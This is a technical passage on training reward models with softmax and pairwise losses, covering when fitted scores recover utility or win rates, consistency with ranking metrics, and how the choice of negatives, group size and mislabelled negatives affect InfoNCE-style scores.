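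Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the pairwise loss recovers reward differences as the number of comparisons grows, if training gets close enough to the minimum. They represent each prompt and response by an embedding, a fixed vector of numbers, and assume that the true reward is a smooth function of it. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the offset $c(x)$.

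Sun and colleagues' error bound contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is roughly the probability that the first response wins. The factor is 4 for an even match and 101 at $p=0.99$, so the same error in the predicted probability causes an error about 25 times as large in the score difference. Lopsided comparisons show which response is better but give very little information about how much better it is. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparing responses fairly close in reward is better.

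### Scores as win rates

Human choices are unlikely to follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, and a single score per response then cannot fit every group. The minimum still has a simple interpretation under three conditions:

- The labels name only the winner.
- Each of the $K$ places in a group is filled by an independent draw from one distribution $\mu$ over responses to the prompt, and labelers see the places in random order.
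- The average loss has a finite minimum.

Let $O$ be the $K-1$ opponents of a response $y$, and let $W(y,O)$ be the probability that the position holding $y$ wins against them. For simplicity, assume the pool of possible responses is finite.

To get the derivative of the loss with respect to $s(y)$, we add up predicted probability minus target over all places that hold $y$. There are $K$ places, and each holds $y$ with probability $\mu(y)$, so

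$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s(y)}=K\mu(y)\left(\mathbb{E}_O\left[\frac{e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(y)}+\sum_{o\in O}e^{s(o)}}\right]-\mathbb{E}_O\big[W(y,O)\big]\right).$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero. Write $w(y)$ for the second average, which is the chance that $y$ wins against $K-1$ random opponents. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_O\left[\frac{e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(y)}+\sum_{o\in O}e^{s(o)}}\right]=w(y).$$

At the minimum of the loss, the predicted win rate of every response equals its true win rate. Han and Xu derive that, for a finite dataset, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The fitted scores therefore depend only on which groups occurred and how often each item won, not on which items it beat.

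Now replace $s(y)$ on the left side by a variable $t$ and call the result $G(t)$. Two facts about $G$ complete the argument. It is strictly increasing, because raising $t$ raises the fraction for every set of opponents. And it is the same function for every response, because all responses face opponents from the same distribution. The equation then becomes $G(s(y))=w(y)$, or

$$s(y)=G^{-1}(w(y)).$$

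A response with a higher win rate always has a higher score.

The result also holds if the groups are random sets of $K$ different candidates from a finite pool. A and B then face slightly different distributions of opponents, because A can face B but not itself. Suppose A scores higher than B. In a group with both, the softmax gives A the higher probability. In a group with B but not A, replacing B with A gives A a higher probability than B had. A's predicted win rate is therefore higher than B's, and so is its true win rate.

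#### The rank-consistency assumption

To bring in utility, we need to assume that labelers are rank consistent, meaning that if a candidate is replaced by a better one and its opponents stay the same, the replacement is always more likely to win than the original was. In symbols, if $u(y')>u(y)$, then $W(y',O)>W(y,O)$ for every set of opponents $O$.

Suppose two responses satisfy $u(y')>u(y)$. By rank consistency, $y'$ has a better chance than $y$ against each possible set of opponents. Both face the same distribution of opponents, so averaging preserves the inequality and $w(y')>w(y)$. Since $G^{-1}$ is increasing, $s(y')>s(y)$, so the scores are a monotone transform of utility.

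The assumption that raising a candidate's utility always raises its chance of winning is much weaker than the Plackett-Luce assumption. It holds, for example, when labelers pick the candidate with the highest utility plus random error and the errors are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution. That distribution doesn't have to be the Gumbel, which leads to the softmax.

However, the scores preserve only the order of the utilities. Sun and colleagues also consider errors whose difference is standard normal. A utility gap of 1 then gives a win probability of 0.841, and a gap of 2 gives 0.977. To reproduce these probabilities with the logistic function, the scores would have to be 1.67 and 3.76 apart, so doubling the utility gap more than doubles the score gap. The function $G$ also depends on the group size and the pool of responses, so changing either can change the spacing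 of the scores even when preferences stay the same.

As an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model, Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single response, whether it won. With unlimited data, the classifier's output before the logistic function is $\log\big(w(y)/(1-w(y))\big)$, another increasing function of the win rate. With random opponents, the classifier and the pairwise loss therefore rank responses in the same order, and only the spacing between their scores differs.

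Rank consistency can fail when a group contains near-duplicates or when annotators split into camps with different tastes. If the positives come from a different source than the negatives, as in InfoNCE, the scores also reflect how the two sources differ.

### Unequal opponents

The argument breaks down if some responses face harder opponents than others. Consider four candidates whose true order is A, B, C, D, with these probabilities that the candidate in the row beats the one in the column:

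| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.48 | – | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | – | 0.60 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – |

Rank consistency holds because, with 0.5 in the empty cells, the numbers in every column fall from top to bottom. A better candidate therefore always has a better chance against a given opponent.

Now suppose that labelers only ever compare A with C, C with D, and B with D. Three comparisons between four candidates form a chain, so the fit can match all three probabilities exactly:

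$$s_A-s_C=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.405,\qquad s_C-s_D=0.405,\qquad s_B-s_D=\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}=2.197.$$

A then scores 0.811 above D and B scores 2.197 above D, so the fit puts B above A by 1.386, although A is better. Unlimited labels on these three pairs would not change the result.

B's score benefits because B was compared only with D, which it beats easily. A was compared only with C, which has a modest win rate against D. The logistic model converts these results into distances and adds them, which would be valid if choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, but here they don't. Adding the distances gives A a 69% chance of beating D, while the true figure is 95%.

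If labelers compare all six pairs equally often, the average win rates are 0.69 for A, 0.64 for B, 0.48 for C and 0.18 for D. The fitted scores have to follow this order, and A's score is 0.16 higher than B's.

A few comparisons of the missing pairs are not enough to put A above B. If each missing pair gets 1% as many labels as each of the original three, B's score is still 1.26 higher than A's. The order of the scores depends on how often each pair is compared, not only on whether it is compared at all.

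### Labels without noise

If labelers always pick the best candidate in the group, no finite scores minimize the loss. For a pair in the correct order, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap. It is 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.127 at 2 and 0.018 at 4, and it approaches zero without reaching it. Doubling any set of scores that puts every winner first lowers the loss.

The loss has a minimum at finite scores only if, for every way of dividing the candidates into two sets, a member of each set sometimes wins in a group that contains a member of the other. A single candidate that always wins violates this condition, and its score then rises without limit.

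In practice, developers stop training at some point and often penalize large scores, and these choices determine the spacing between scores. Suppose the penalty for one noise-free pair is $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared scores. The gap between the two scores then settles at 2.13 with $\lambda=0.1$ and at 3.91 with $\lambda=0.01$. Neither gap depends on how much better the winner is. Sun and colleagues cite a related objection by Azar and colleagues, who found that when sampled preferences are deterministic, the Bradley-Terry model can lead to harmful overfitting in methods that train the language model directly on preferences.

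Without noise, winner labels also leave part of the order undetermined. In a finite pool, a candidate can win a group of $K$ only if at least $K-1$ candidates are worse, so the lowest $K-1$ never win. With six candidates and groups of four, there are 15 possible groups. The best candidate wins ten of them, the second-best wins four and the third-best wins one. The other three always lose, so rearranging their utilities among themselves would not change any label.

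The loss treats these three candidates alike. Because the loss is convex, adding a penalty on squared scores that applies equally to all candidates gives these three the same score. A neural network will usually give them different scores, but any correct order among them has to come from what it learned on other prompts. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because only the worst candidate never wins, and full rankings avoid it too.

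Some noise in the labels is therefore useful. When labelers occasionally pick a worse candidate, and do so more often when the gap between candidates is small, the frequency of these picks provides the information about the gap's size.

### Consistency with ranking metrics

Research on search engines instead starts with a measure of ranking quality and looks for losses whose minimum also optimises that measure. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) defines this property, Fisher consistency, to mean that whenever the average loss approaches its lowest possible value, the average ranking error does too.

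The strictest error measure counts a predicted ranking as wrong unless every position is right. Xia and colleagues show that ListMLE is consistent with this measure, and so is ListNet's loss when it uses probabilities of complete rankings. They assume that, for any two neighbours in the best order, a ranking that places the better one above the other is more probable than the same ranking with the two swapped. The Plackett-Luce model meets this condition, which plays the same role for rankings that rank consistency plays for winner labels. The paper only sketches the proof of its main theorem and omits the proofs that the individual losses meet the theorem's conditions.

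The theorem also assumes that the scores for each list can take any values. But a reward model must give a response the same score in every group, and the four-candidate example shows that the constraints from different groups can conflict. The result therefore applies most directly to prompts with one fixed set of candidates.

#### NDCG

Search engines usually care most about the top of the list. The standard measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. For grades $g_i$ and predicted ranks $r_i$, the discounted cumulative gain is

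$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{2^{g_i}-1}{\log_2(1+r_i)},$$

and NDCG is this number divided by the DCG of the best possible order. It equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

Grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0 have gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0, and the best order has a DCG of 9.39. Swapping the top two responses reduces NDCG to 0.84, while swapping the bottom two reduces it only to 0.99.

For labels that mark each candidate as relevant or not, Bruch and colleagues prove that the softmax loss limits how bad the ranking can be:

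$$\text{mean NDCG}\ge e^{-\text{mean loss}}.$$

The same bound holds for the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant candidate. An average loss of 0.1 guarantees a mean NDCG of at least 0.90. The bound does not hold for graded labels.

The guarantee is also loose when labelers disagree. With the choice probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 from the first example, the loss cannot fall below their entropy of 1.14, so the guaranteed average NDCG is never above 0.32, while the correct order achieves 0.79.

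A loss can be an upper bound on the NDCG error without being consistent with NDCG. In *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, Bruch (2021) gives the example of a loss that always equals 2, which bounds the error, but minimising it does not improve the ranking. Bruch also notes that cross-entropy is not consistent with NDCG in general.

When labels vary, the result for one group implies that the softmax loss sorts candidates by their average target. Maximising expected NDCG instead requires sorting them by their average normalised gain, where each gain is divided by the best possible DCG before averaging. The two averages can give different orders. For example, if half the labelers grade A 1 and B 0, and the other half grade A 3 and B 5, ListNet's target at $T=1$ averages 0.425 for A and 0.575 for B, so the loss puts B first. The expected NDCG is 0.82 with B first and 0.87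 with A first.

According to Bruch, the remedy is to divide each term of the loss by the best possible DCG for that label, which follows from a 2011 result by Ravikumar and colleagues. The weights in the loss then have to follow the gains as well. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses the same earlier work to show that the softmax loss is consistent with plain DCG when each label marks one relevant item. It writes the loss as a Bregman divergence, a type of distance whose average over varying labels is smallest at the mean label. Sorting by the mean label maximizes expected DCG in this case.

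The analysis is simpler with winner labels. The winner has a gain of 1, so the best possible DCG is always 1 and NDCG equals DCG. For a fixed group of responses, the softmax loss is then consistent with NDCG, because minimizing the expected loss and maximizing the expected NDCG both rank the responses by their probability of being chosen.

Bruch's other favourable case is graded data in which no query occurs twice, so each query has one fixed set of grades and there is nothing to average. This is less reassuring for a reward model, because the argument treats the recorded grades as the truth, even though a different labeler might have graded the same prompt differently.

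### Guarantees about pairwise order

For reward models, the more natural measure is whether the scores put two responses in the right order. Published results on this appear to conflict.

Duchi and colleagues study partial preferences, such as comparisons between some of the pairs, and measure error by the weighted number of pairs in the wrong order. They show that many commonly used pairwise losses are inconsistent with this measure, even when the labels have little noise, and that minimising any consistent loss is, in general, computationally intractable.

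The problem appears in the four-candidate example with 1% as many labels on the missing pairs. The order A, B, C, D has the fewest weighted errors, but minimizing the logistic loss puts B first. Duchi and colleagues propose solving the problem by combining many people's judgments on the same query before computing the loss. That is difficult for a preference dataset with only one judgment per prompt.

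Sun and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a reward model only needs order consistency, which means ordering any two responses as the true reward does. This includes responses to different prompts, even though comparisons within prompts cannot determine their order. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators also agrees with the true reward.

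The theorem requires the model to match the annotations very closely. It has two small parameters, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, and the model must agree with the annotations at least $1-\delta\epsilon$ of the time, which is 99.9% for $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$. The annotators must also be right at least 99.5% of the time on all but a fraction $\kappa$ of the comparisons. Under these conditions, the model orders at least $0.86-\kappa$ of the pairs correctly.

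No model can agree with annotators that often if they make random errors. In Sun and colleagues' own example, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly, or 84% if they are more discerning or the responses are more varied. The guarantee doesn't cover either case. It supports agreement with clean labels as a sensible goal, but it doesn't explain why training on noisy labels works.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes much weaker assumptions about the annotators. It considers any classification-calibrated loss, which means that for a single pair, the score gap that minimises the expected loss gives the more popular response the higher score. The logistic loss and many others have this property. The paper proves that the minimiser ranks all responses correctly if a majority prefers the response with the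 higher true reward in every pair and every pair has some chance of being compared.

For the logistic loss, this conclusion is too strong. The four-candidate example with a few labels on every pair meets both assumptions, and the minimiser still scores B above A. The proof has a gap because it relies on a classification theorem in which the prediction for a pair can be any function of the two responses. A reward model can only predict a difference of two scores. With the logistic loss, the best prediction for each pair is its log-odds, and score differences can match all the log-odds at once only if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

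The conclusion does hold for two of the losses that Nishimori and colleagues recommend, the sigmoid and ramp losses. Both level off, so once the gap between two scores is large, widening it further barely lowers the loss. The best prediction for each pair is then a large gap in the right direction, and any scores in the correct order can provide that for all pairs at once if we scale them up enough. As Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge, these losses recover only the order and not the distances, whereas the logistic loss recovers reward differences under the Bradley-Terry model.

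All of these results assume unlimited data, and one of the paper's experiments shows how much that matters. Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the true reward, and flipped some of the labels at random. Even with 40% of labels flipped, the larger digit would win most comparisons, and because the pairs were random, the logistic loss should in theory recover the correct order. But its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% without flips to 58.3% with 40% flipped, while the ramp loss's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 70.8%.

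## Choosing the candidates and the negatives

A candidate group can be judged or constructed. In a judged group, the developer samples $K$ responses and a judge picks the best one, as in Ziegler and colleagues' four-way choices. In a constructed group, the developer takes the positive from one source and the negatives from another, as in InfoNCE. Nobody compares the candidates, and the label records only which source each response came from. The same softmax loss can be used for both kinds of group, but the resulting scores mean different things.

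If choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, how the developer samples the groups to be judged does not bias the scores, because the same utilities fit every group exactly. The developer can fill groups with strong responses or mix several models, as long as the groups still link all the responses to a prompt. But the decision to keep a group must not depend on the judge's choice. For example, deleting B's wins over A as apparent mistakes would inflate A's odds over B.

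### The score as a density ratio

For constructed groups, let $p_+(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of the positives and $q(y\mid x)$ that of the negatives. Suppose the developer draws one positive and $K-1$ negatives independently and shuffles them. The probability of getting the responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ with the positive in position $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{K}\,p_+(y_i\mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}q(y_j\mid x).$$

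To find the probability that position $i$ holds the positive, given the responses but not the labels, we divide this expression by its sum over all positions. Dividing top and bottom by the product of all $K$ values of $q$ then leaves

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{p_+(y_i\mid x)/q(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_{j\in S}p_+(y_j\mid x)/q(y_j\mid x)}.$$

The cross-entropy is smallest when the softmax probabilities equal these, so

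$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

This is the ratio that van den Oord and colleagues found for InfoNCE. The result holds for any group size if the model is flexible enough and every possible positive can appear as a negative.

Erol and colleagues apply the utility-plus-noise model of choice to InfoNCE and question whether the noise is really Gumbel. But in constructed groups, the softmax follows from Bayes' rule without any assumption about noise. The limited range of scores can still be a problem. The scores they study are based on cosine similarity, which lies between -1 and 1, so they cannot represent very large ratios.

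Utility doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the score only if better responses are more common among the positives than among the negatives. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, analyse a case in which the relation is exact. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a reference policy, a fixed language model that generates responses, and let the positives follow

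$$p_+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where the normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Reinforcement learning aims for this distribution when it maximises expected utility minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. If the negatives come from the reference policy itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels from the ratio and the score is $u/\beta$ plus a prompt offset.

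Chen and colleagues' method trains on $K$ responses with known rewards. Its target is the probability that each response is the positive, which is ListNet's target with the rewards as grades. Because every response has a grade, the responses can come from any source and don't need to include samples from $p_+$.

The positives and negatives can also be accepted and rejected samples from one policy. If a checker accepts response $y$ with probability $a(x,y)$, the accepted samples follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,a$ and the rejected ones follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}(1-a)$, up to normalizing constants, so the score is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ plus an offset. If the negatives are unfiltered samples instead, the score is $\log a$ plus an offset, and both scores rise with the probability of acceptance.

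### A reversal and its correction

If the negatives come from a different policy, the score can rank responses in the wrong order. Let A have utility 2 and B utility 1, with $\beta=1$, and let the reference policy produce them equally often. Suppose that A states its conclusion first, and that the model supplying the negatives does this so consistently that it produces A ten times as often as B. If these are the only two responses, the numbers are:

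| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 2 | 1 |
| Probability among positives | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Probability among negatives | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Log ratio | -0.218 | 1.085 |

The learned difference is $s_A-s_B=1-\ln 10=-1.30$, so the worse response gets the higher score. A is the more common positive, but it is so common among the negatives that in 79% of the pairs containing both responses, B is the positive. More data or larger groups would not help, because the loss trains the model to predict which source a response probably came from, and -1.30 is the correct difference for that task.

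The correction is to put a different quantity, or logit, into the softmax:

$$s(x,y)+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x).$$

At the minimum this sum equals $\log(p_+/q)$ plus an offset. The $\log q$ terms cancel, leaving $s=\log(p_+/\pi_{\text{ref}})+c(x)=u/\beta+c(x)$. In the example, the $\log q$ term contributes -2.30 to the difference between A and B, so the score difference must be 1 for the total to be -1.30.

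Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, use the same correction without the reference term, because they want to estimate $\log p_+$ itself. They subtract $\log q$ from the score of every candidate, including the positive. Pu and colleagues adjust only the negatives. Their version is biased when groups are small, although they call it unbiased. In the example with one negative per positive, it gives a difference of -0.53, which still puts B first. This adjustment is based on importance sampling, and Ma and Collins point out that the error in importance sampling disappears only as the number of negatives grows.

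If the negatives come from a language model whose token probabilities are available, a developer can compute $\log q$ for a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. These log-probabilities must come from the distribution used for sampling, because changing the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens changes $q$. $q$ is unknown for human-written responses, responses from a closed model whose probabilities are unavailable, and responses from a pipeline with undocumented filters.

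Even an exact correction may not help much. If two models' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.05 per token, they differ by 25 over a 500-token response, far more than the utility gaps in these examples. The softmax probabilities are then close to 0 or 1 for most groups, so these groups contain information about which model wrote each response but almost none about its quality. Sampling all the candidates from one policy and having a judge compare them is usually better.

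### When pairwise data give a density ratio

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study the case of two candidates. They prove that if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model with score $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Conversely, any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have come from two independent sources.

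The preferred and rejected responses are not independent when someone writes the preferred one by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong violations of independence as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data, and they suggest statistical tests of independence for simpler settings. However, such a test can also reject data that the model fits. If a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model compares two samples from one policy, the probability that $y$ wins and $y'$ loses is proportional to $\pi(y)\pi(y')\,\sigma(u(y)-u(y'))$. This doesn't split into a factor for the winner and a factor for the loser, so the two are dependent even though the model fits perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the model holds if and only if the odds of the two outcomes for each pair equal a ratio $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$.

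Many pairs of sources lead to the same score, because any $p_-$ will do if $p_+$ is proportional to $p_-e^{u}$. Some need far more data than others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that govern how much. One is the margin, the true score difference between the responses that the model will have to order. A wide margin leaves room for error. The other is connectivity:

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}.$$

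Here $f$ and $g$ range over the scoring functions that the model could learn, $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ gives to a training pair, and the variance is taken over test responses to the same prompt and averaged over prompts. Connectivity is low if two scoring functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons and still disagree about the test responses. Their bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs in the right order, combines both quantities. For any $k>0$,

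$$\text{accuracy}\ge P(|\text{margin}|\ge k)-\frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\lambda},$$

where $D$ is a constant and $C_n$ shrinks as the number of comparisons $n$ grows.

Widely spaced scores are easier to order but harder to estimate, so the advice to seek wide margins need not contradict Sun and colleagues, who favoured comparisons between responses close in reward. $C_n$ reflects this difficulty of estimation through a factor much like the one in their bound, $1/[\sigma(2B)(1-\sigma(2B))]$, where $B$ is the largest score the model allows. The factor is about 10 for $B=1$ and 405 for $B=3$.

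#### Experiments on margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on 16 artificial items whose true scores came from a small neural network. Spacing each item's scores evenly, without changing their order, improved accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons. They then varied the negatives from very easy to very hard by setting $p_-$ proportional to $e^{\alpha u}$, with $\alpha$ from -16 to 16. Connectivity was low and accuracy was poor at both extremes. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and choosing the negatives to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

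One test on real data used four linear reward models, each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset, with fixed embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All four were tested on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
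| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets that emphasise safety, despite its smaller margin, which supports the idea that connectivity matters. But this comparison covers only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of coming from the same distribution as the test data.

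### Why the softmax form tolerates a changing normaliser

InfoNCE is a noise-contrastive estimation method. These methods fit a model of the data by training it to tell real data from noise. Ma and Collins compare a ranking version, which is the softmax over a group, with a binary version, which classifies each candidate separately as a positive or a negative.

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the binary version predicts that a candidate is positive with probability $\sigma(s)$. The true probability is $p_+/(p_++q)$, so the best score is exactly $\log(p_+/q)$, without a free offset. If the negatives come from the reference policy, this means

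$$s(x,y)=\frac{u(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

The model therefore has to learn $\log Z(x)$ for every prompt. In the softmax, $\log Z(x)$ is the same for all candidates and cancels.

With the binary loss, a scorer that is too simple can learn the wrong weight on the utility. Consider a case with two equally common prompts, each with two equally likely responses, and $\beta=1$. The utilities are 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 2 and 3 for the second, and the scorer can learn only a weight on the utility and a constant. The softmax loss gives the correct weight, 1. For the binary loss, $\log Z$ is 0.62 for the first prompt and 2.62 for the second, and subtracting it from the utilities gives ideal scores of -0.62 and 0.38 for both prompts. No straight line fits all four points, and the best weight is only 0.19.

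A large network might learn the log normaliser, $\log Z(x)$, from the prompt, but Ma and Collins note that this imposes a separate constraint for every prompt. They prove that the ranking version recovers the right distribution for any number of negatives, even when the normaliser varies between prompts, while the binary version may not unless the model can learn the normaliser. For this reason, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) used the ranking version in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* to train a model of how an environment responds to an agent's actions.

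Chen and colleagues favour a binary loss for a different purpose, to fix the absolute level of the scores. However, this level doesn't measure absolute quality, because the zero point depends on what the reference policy usually produces for each prompt. In the example, responses with utilities 3 and 1 both have an ideal score of 0.38, because each is the better response to its prompt.

### Group size

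With constructed groups and a perfect fit, group size doesn't change what the scores recover. Larger groups take more compute, since each extra candidate needs another pass through the model. Group size also affects how precisely a finite dataset determines the scores. When people judge the groups, more candidates also give them more to read and may change how they choose.

Group size also affects how many groups are usable when a checker marks responses right or wrong. If a fraction $p$ of the policy's responses are right, a group of $K$ responses contains both kinds with probability $1-p^K-(1-p)^K$. For a hard prompt with $p=0.1$, this probability is 34% with four responses, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen.

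*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared one negative with three when training language models to follow instructions with many constraints. An existing model wrote the positive response from the full instruction and the negatives from altered versions that omitted half of the subjective constraints, omitted all of them, or reversed them. With this training stage alone, using three negatives raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76.3% to 79.4% on the IFEval benchmark and from 34.0% to 38.4% on IFBench. The gains for a second model were similar.

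These were single runs, and Hong and colleagues trained the language model directly rather than a reward model. The three negatives also contain three different kinds of mistake, so the gain may come from variety rather than number. Hong and colleagues justify extra negatives by noting that they tighten InfoNCE's bound on mutual information, a measure of how much the prompt reveals about the response, but a tighter bound doesn't bring the score closer to utility. Their better choice was to have the same model write the positive and the negatives, so that its habits of style largely cancel in the density ratio.

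### Negatives close in quality

An easy negative soon contributes almost nothing to training, because the gradient on its score equals its softmax probability, which is close to zero. *RzenEmbed* (2025), which trains a model to match queries with text and images, names the dominance of easy negatives in a typical batch and the presence of false negatives as the two main weaknesses of InfoNCE.

Many easy negatives can also weaken the signal from a hard one. Suppose a hard negative has the same score as the positive, and all other negatives score 3 points lower. The size of the loss gradient on the hard negative's score is 0.50 with no other negatives, 0.37 in a group of 16 candidates and 0.02 in a group of 1,000. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) reports a related effect in training sentence embeddings. Moving the hard negatives from a separate binary loss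 into the InfoNCE denominator slightly improved retrieval. However, on a test with negated sentences, it reduced the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores separate matches from non-matches, by 0.182.

In constructed groups, hard negatives can distort the score. If the positives follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{u}$ and the developer selects negatives so that they follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{au}$, the score becomes

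$$s(x,y)=(1-a)\,u(x,y)+c(x).$$

At $a=0.5$ the differences are halved, at $a=1$ the score carries no information about utility, and above 1 the order reverses. Pukdee and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by changing the positives to match each choice of negatives. A developer who doesn't know the utilities cannot do that. Judged groups avoid the problem because the judge compares the hard candidates directly.

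The source of hard negatives also affects accuracy in practice. *Beyond Binary* (2026) trains a model to score possible actions in a graphical user interface and compares two sources of hard negatives, keeping their number the same. The model ranked the correct action first 60.5% of the time when the negatives were the incorrect actions it scored highest, and 66.2% of the time when a separate vision-language model generated the negatives. This is probably because generated actions resemble the mistakes that the scorer will have to judge in use.

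### Negatives from other prompts

The cheapest negatives are responses to other prompts in the same batch. Let $m(y)$ be the distribution of responses over all prompts. With $q=m$ and positives from $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{u/\beta}$, the score is

$$s(x,y)=\frac{u(x,y)}{\beta}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{m(y)}+c(x).$$

The second term measures relevance, meaning how much more likely the response is for this prompt than for prompts in general. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) gives the same kind of ratio for models that match images with captions. For a long response that mentions details of the prompt, the relevance term can be much larger than any difference in utility, so a detailed wrong answer may outscore a short correct one that would fit many prompts.

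A few borrowed negatives can still be useful, because a reward model that has seen only on-topic responses may score off-topic ones unpredictably. Suppose each negative comes from the reference policy with probability $1-\epsilon$ and from another prompt with probability $\epsilon$. The score is then

$$s(x,y)=\frac{u(x,y)}{\beta}-\log\Big(1-\epsilon+\epsilon\,\frac{m(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)+c(x).$$

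For responses specific to the prompt, $m(y)$ is much smaller than $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so the second term is nearly constant and the scores preserve differences in utility between these responses. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a response loses about 4.7 points relative to prompt-specific ones if it is 1,000 times as common across all prompts as it is under the reference policy for this prompt.

### Mislabelled negatives

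A borrowed or automatically selected negative may be a good response. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes an extreme case in which short answers, such as drug names, recur across thousands of exam questions, so an answer borrowed from another question is often correct for the current one. The paper masks repeated answers so that they don't enter the denominator.

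The damage depends on which good responses end up among the negatives. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the negatives are really random draws from $p_+$, and $r$ is the uncontaminated ratio $p_+/q$, the score becomes

$$s=\log\frac{r}{1-\epsilon+\epsilon r}+c(x).$$

This still rises with $r$, so the responses keep their order, but the scores of the best responses move closer together. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the score gap between ratios of 10 and 100 falls from 2.30 to 0.56.

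Mining for hard negatives is riskier because it most often selects the best responses as negatives. *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (2026), a study of document ranking, found that InfoNCE worked well with negatives from the top 500 search results but was sensitive to false negatives in harder pools. The paper attributes this to the greater share of relevant documents in the top 50. A developer who uses very hard negatives should therefore have a judge or checker verify them.

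### Groups with no positive or no negative

When the responses in a group are all correct or all incorrect, the simplest fix is to drop the group, as the Qwen developers did, or to sample more responses.

Adding a human-written solution to an all-wrong group turns a judged group into a constructed one. If most positives for hard prompts are human-written and all negatives come from a model, the scorer can lower its loss by recognising human style.

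Groups with no correct response can be informative if the softmax includes a "none of these" option with a fixed score of zero. Raising every candidate's score then makes "none" less likely, so the prompt offset no longer cancels. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) adds an extra class, called an anchor, for this purpose and recovers the density ratio without an unknown multiplier. For judged groups, a labeler could choose "none" when no response is acceptable. Zero would then mark the labeler's standard of acceptability, and would be comparable across prompts only if that standard stayed the same.

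### When the policy changes

Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses, some of which may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If judged choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, this shift doesn't change the utilities, but few comparisons may link the new responses to those in the training data. The usual remedy is to sample from the current policy, collect new judgments and retrain the reward model.

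Refreshing only the negatives would be a mistake, because the learned score would become flat as training succeeds. The policy approaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{u/\beta}$, which is the distribution of the positives in Chen and colleagues' analysis, so negatives drawn from the policy would end up with the same distribution as the old positives. New judged groups avoid this, because a judge can still tell which of the policy's current responses is better.

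## When choices do not follow the softmax model

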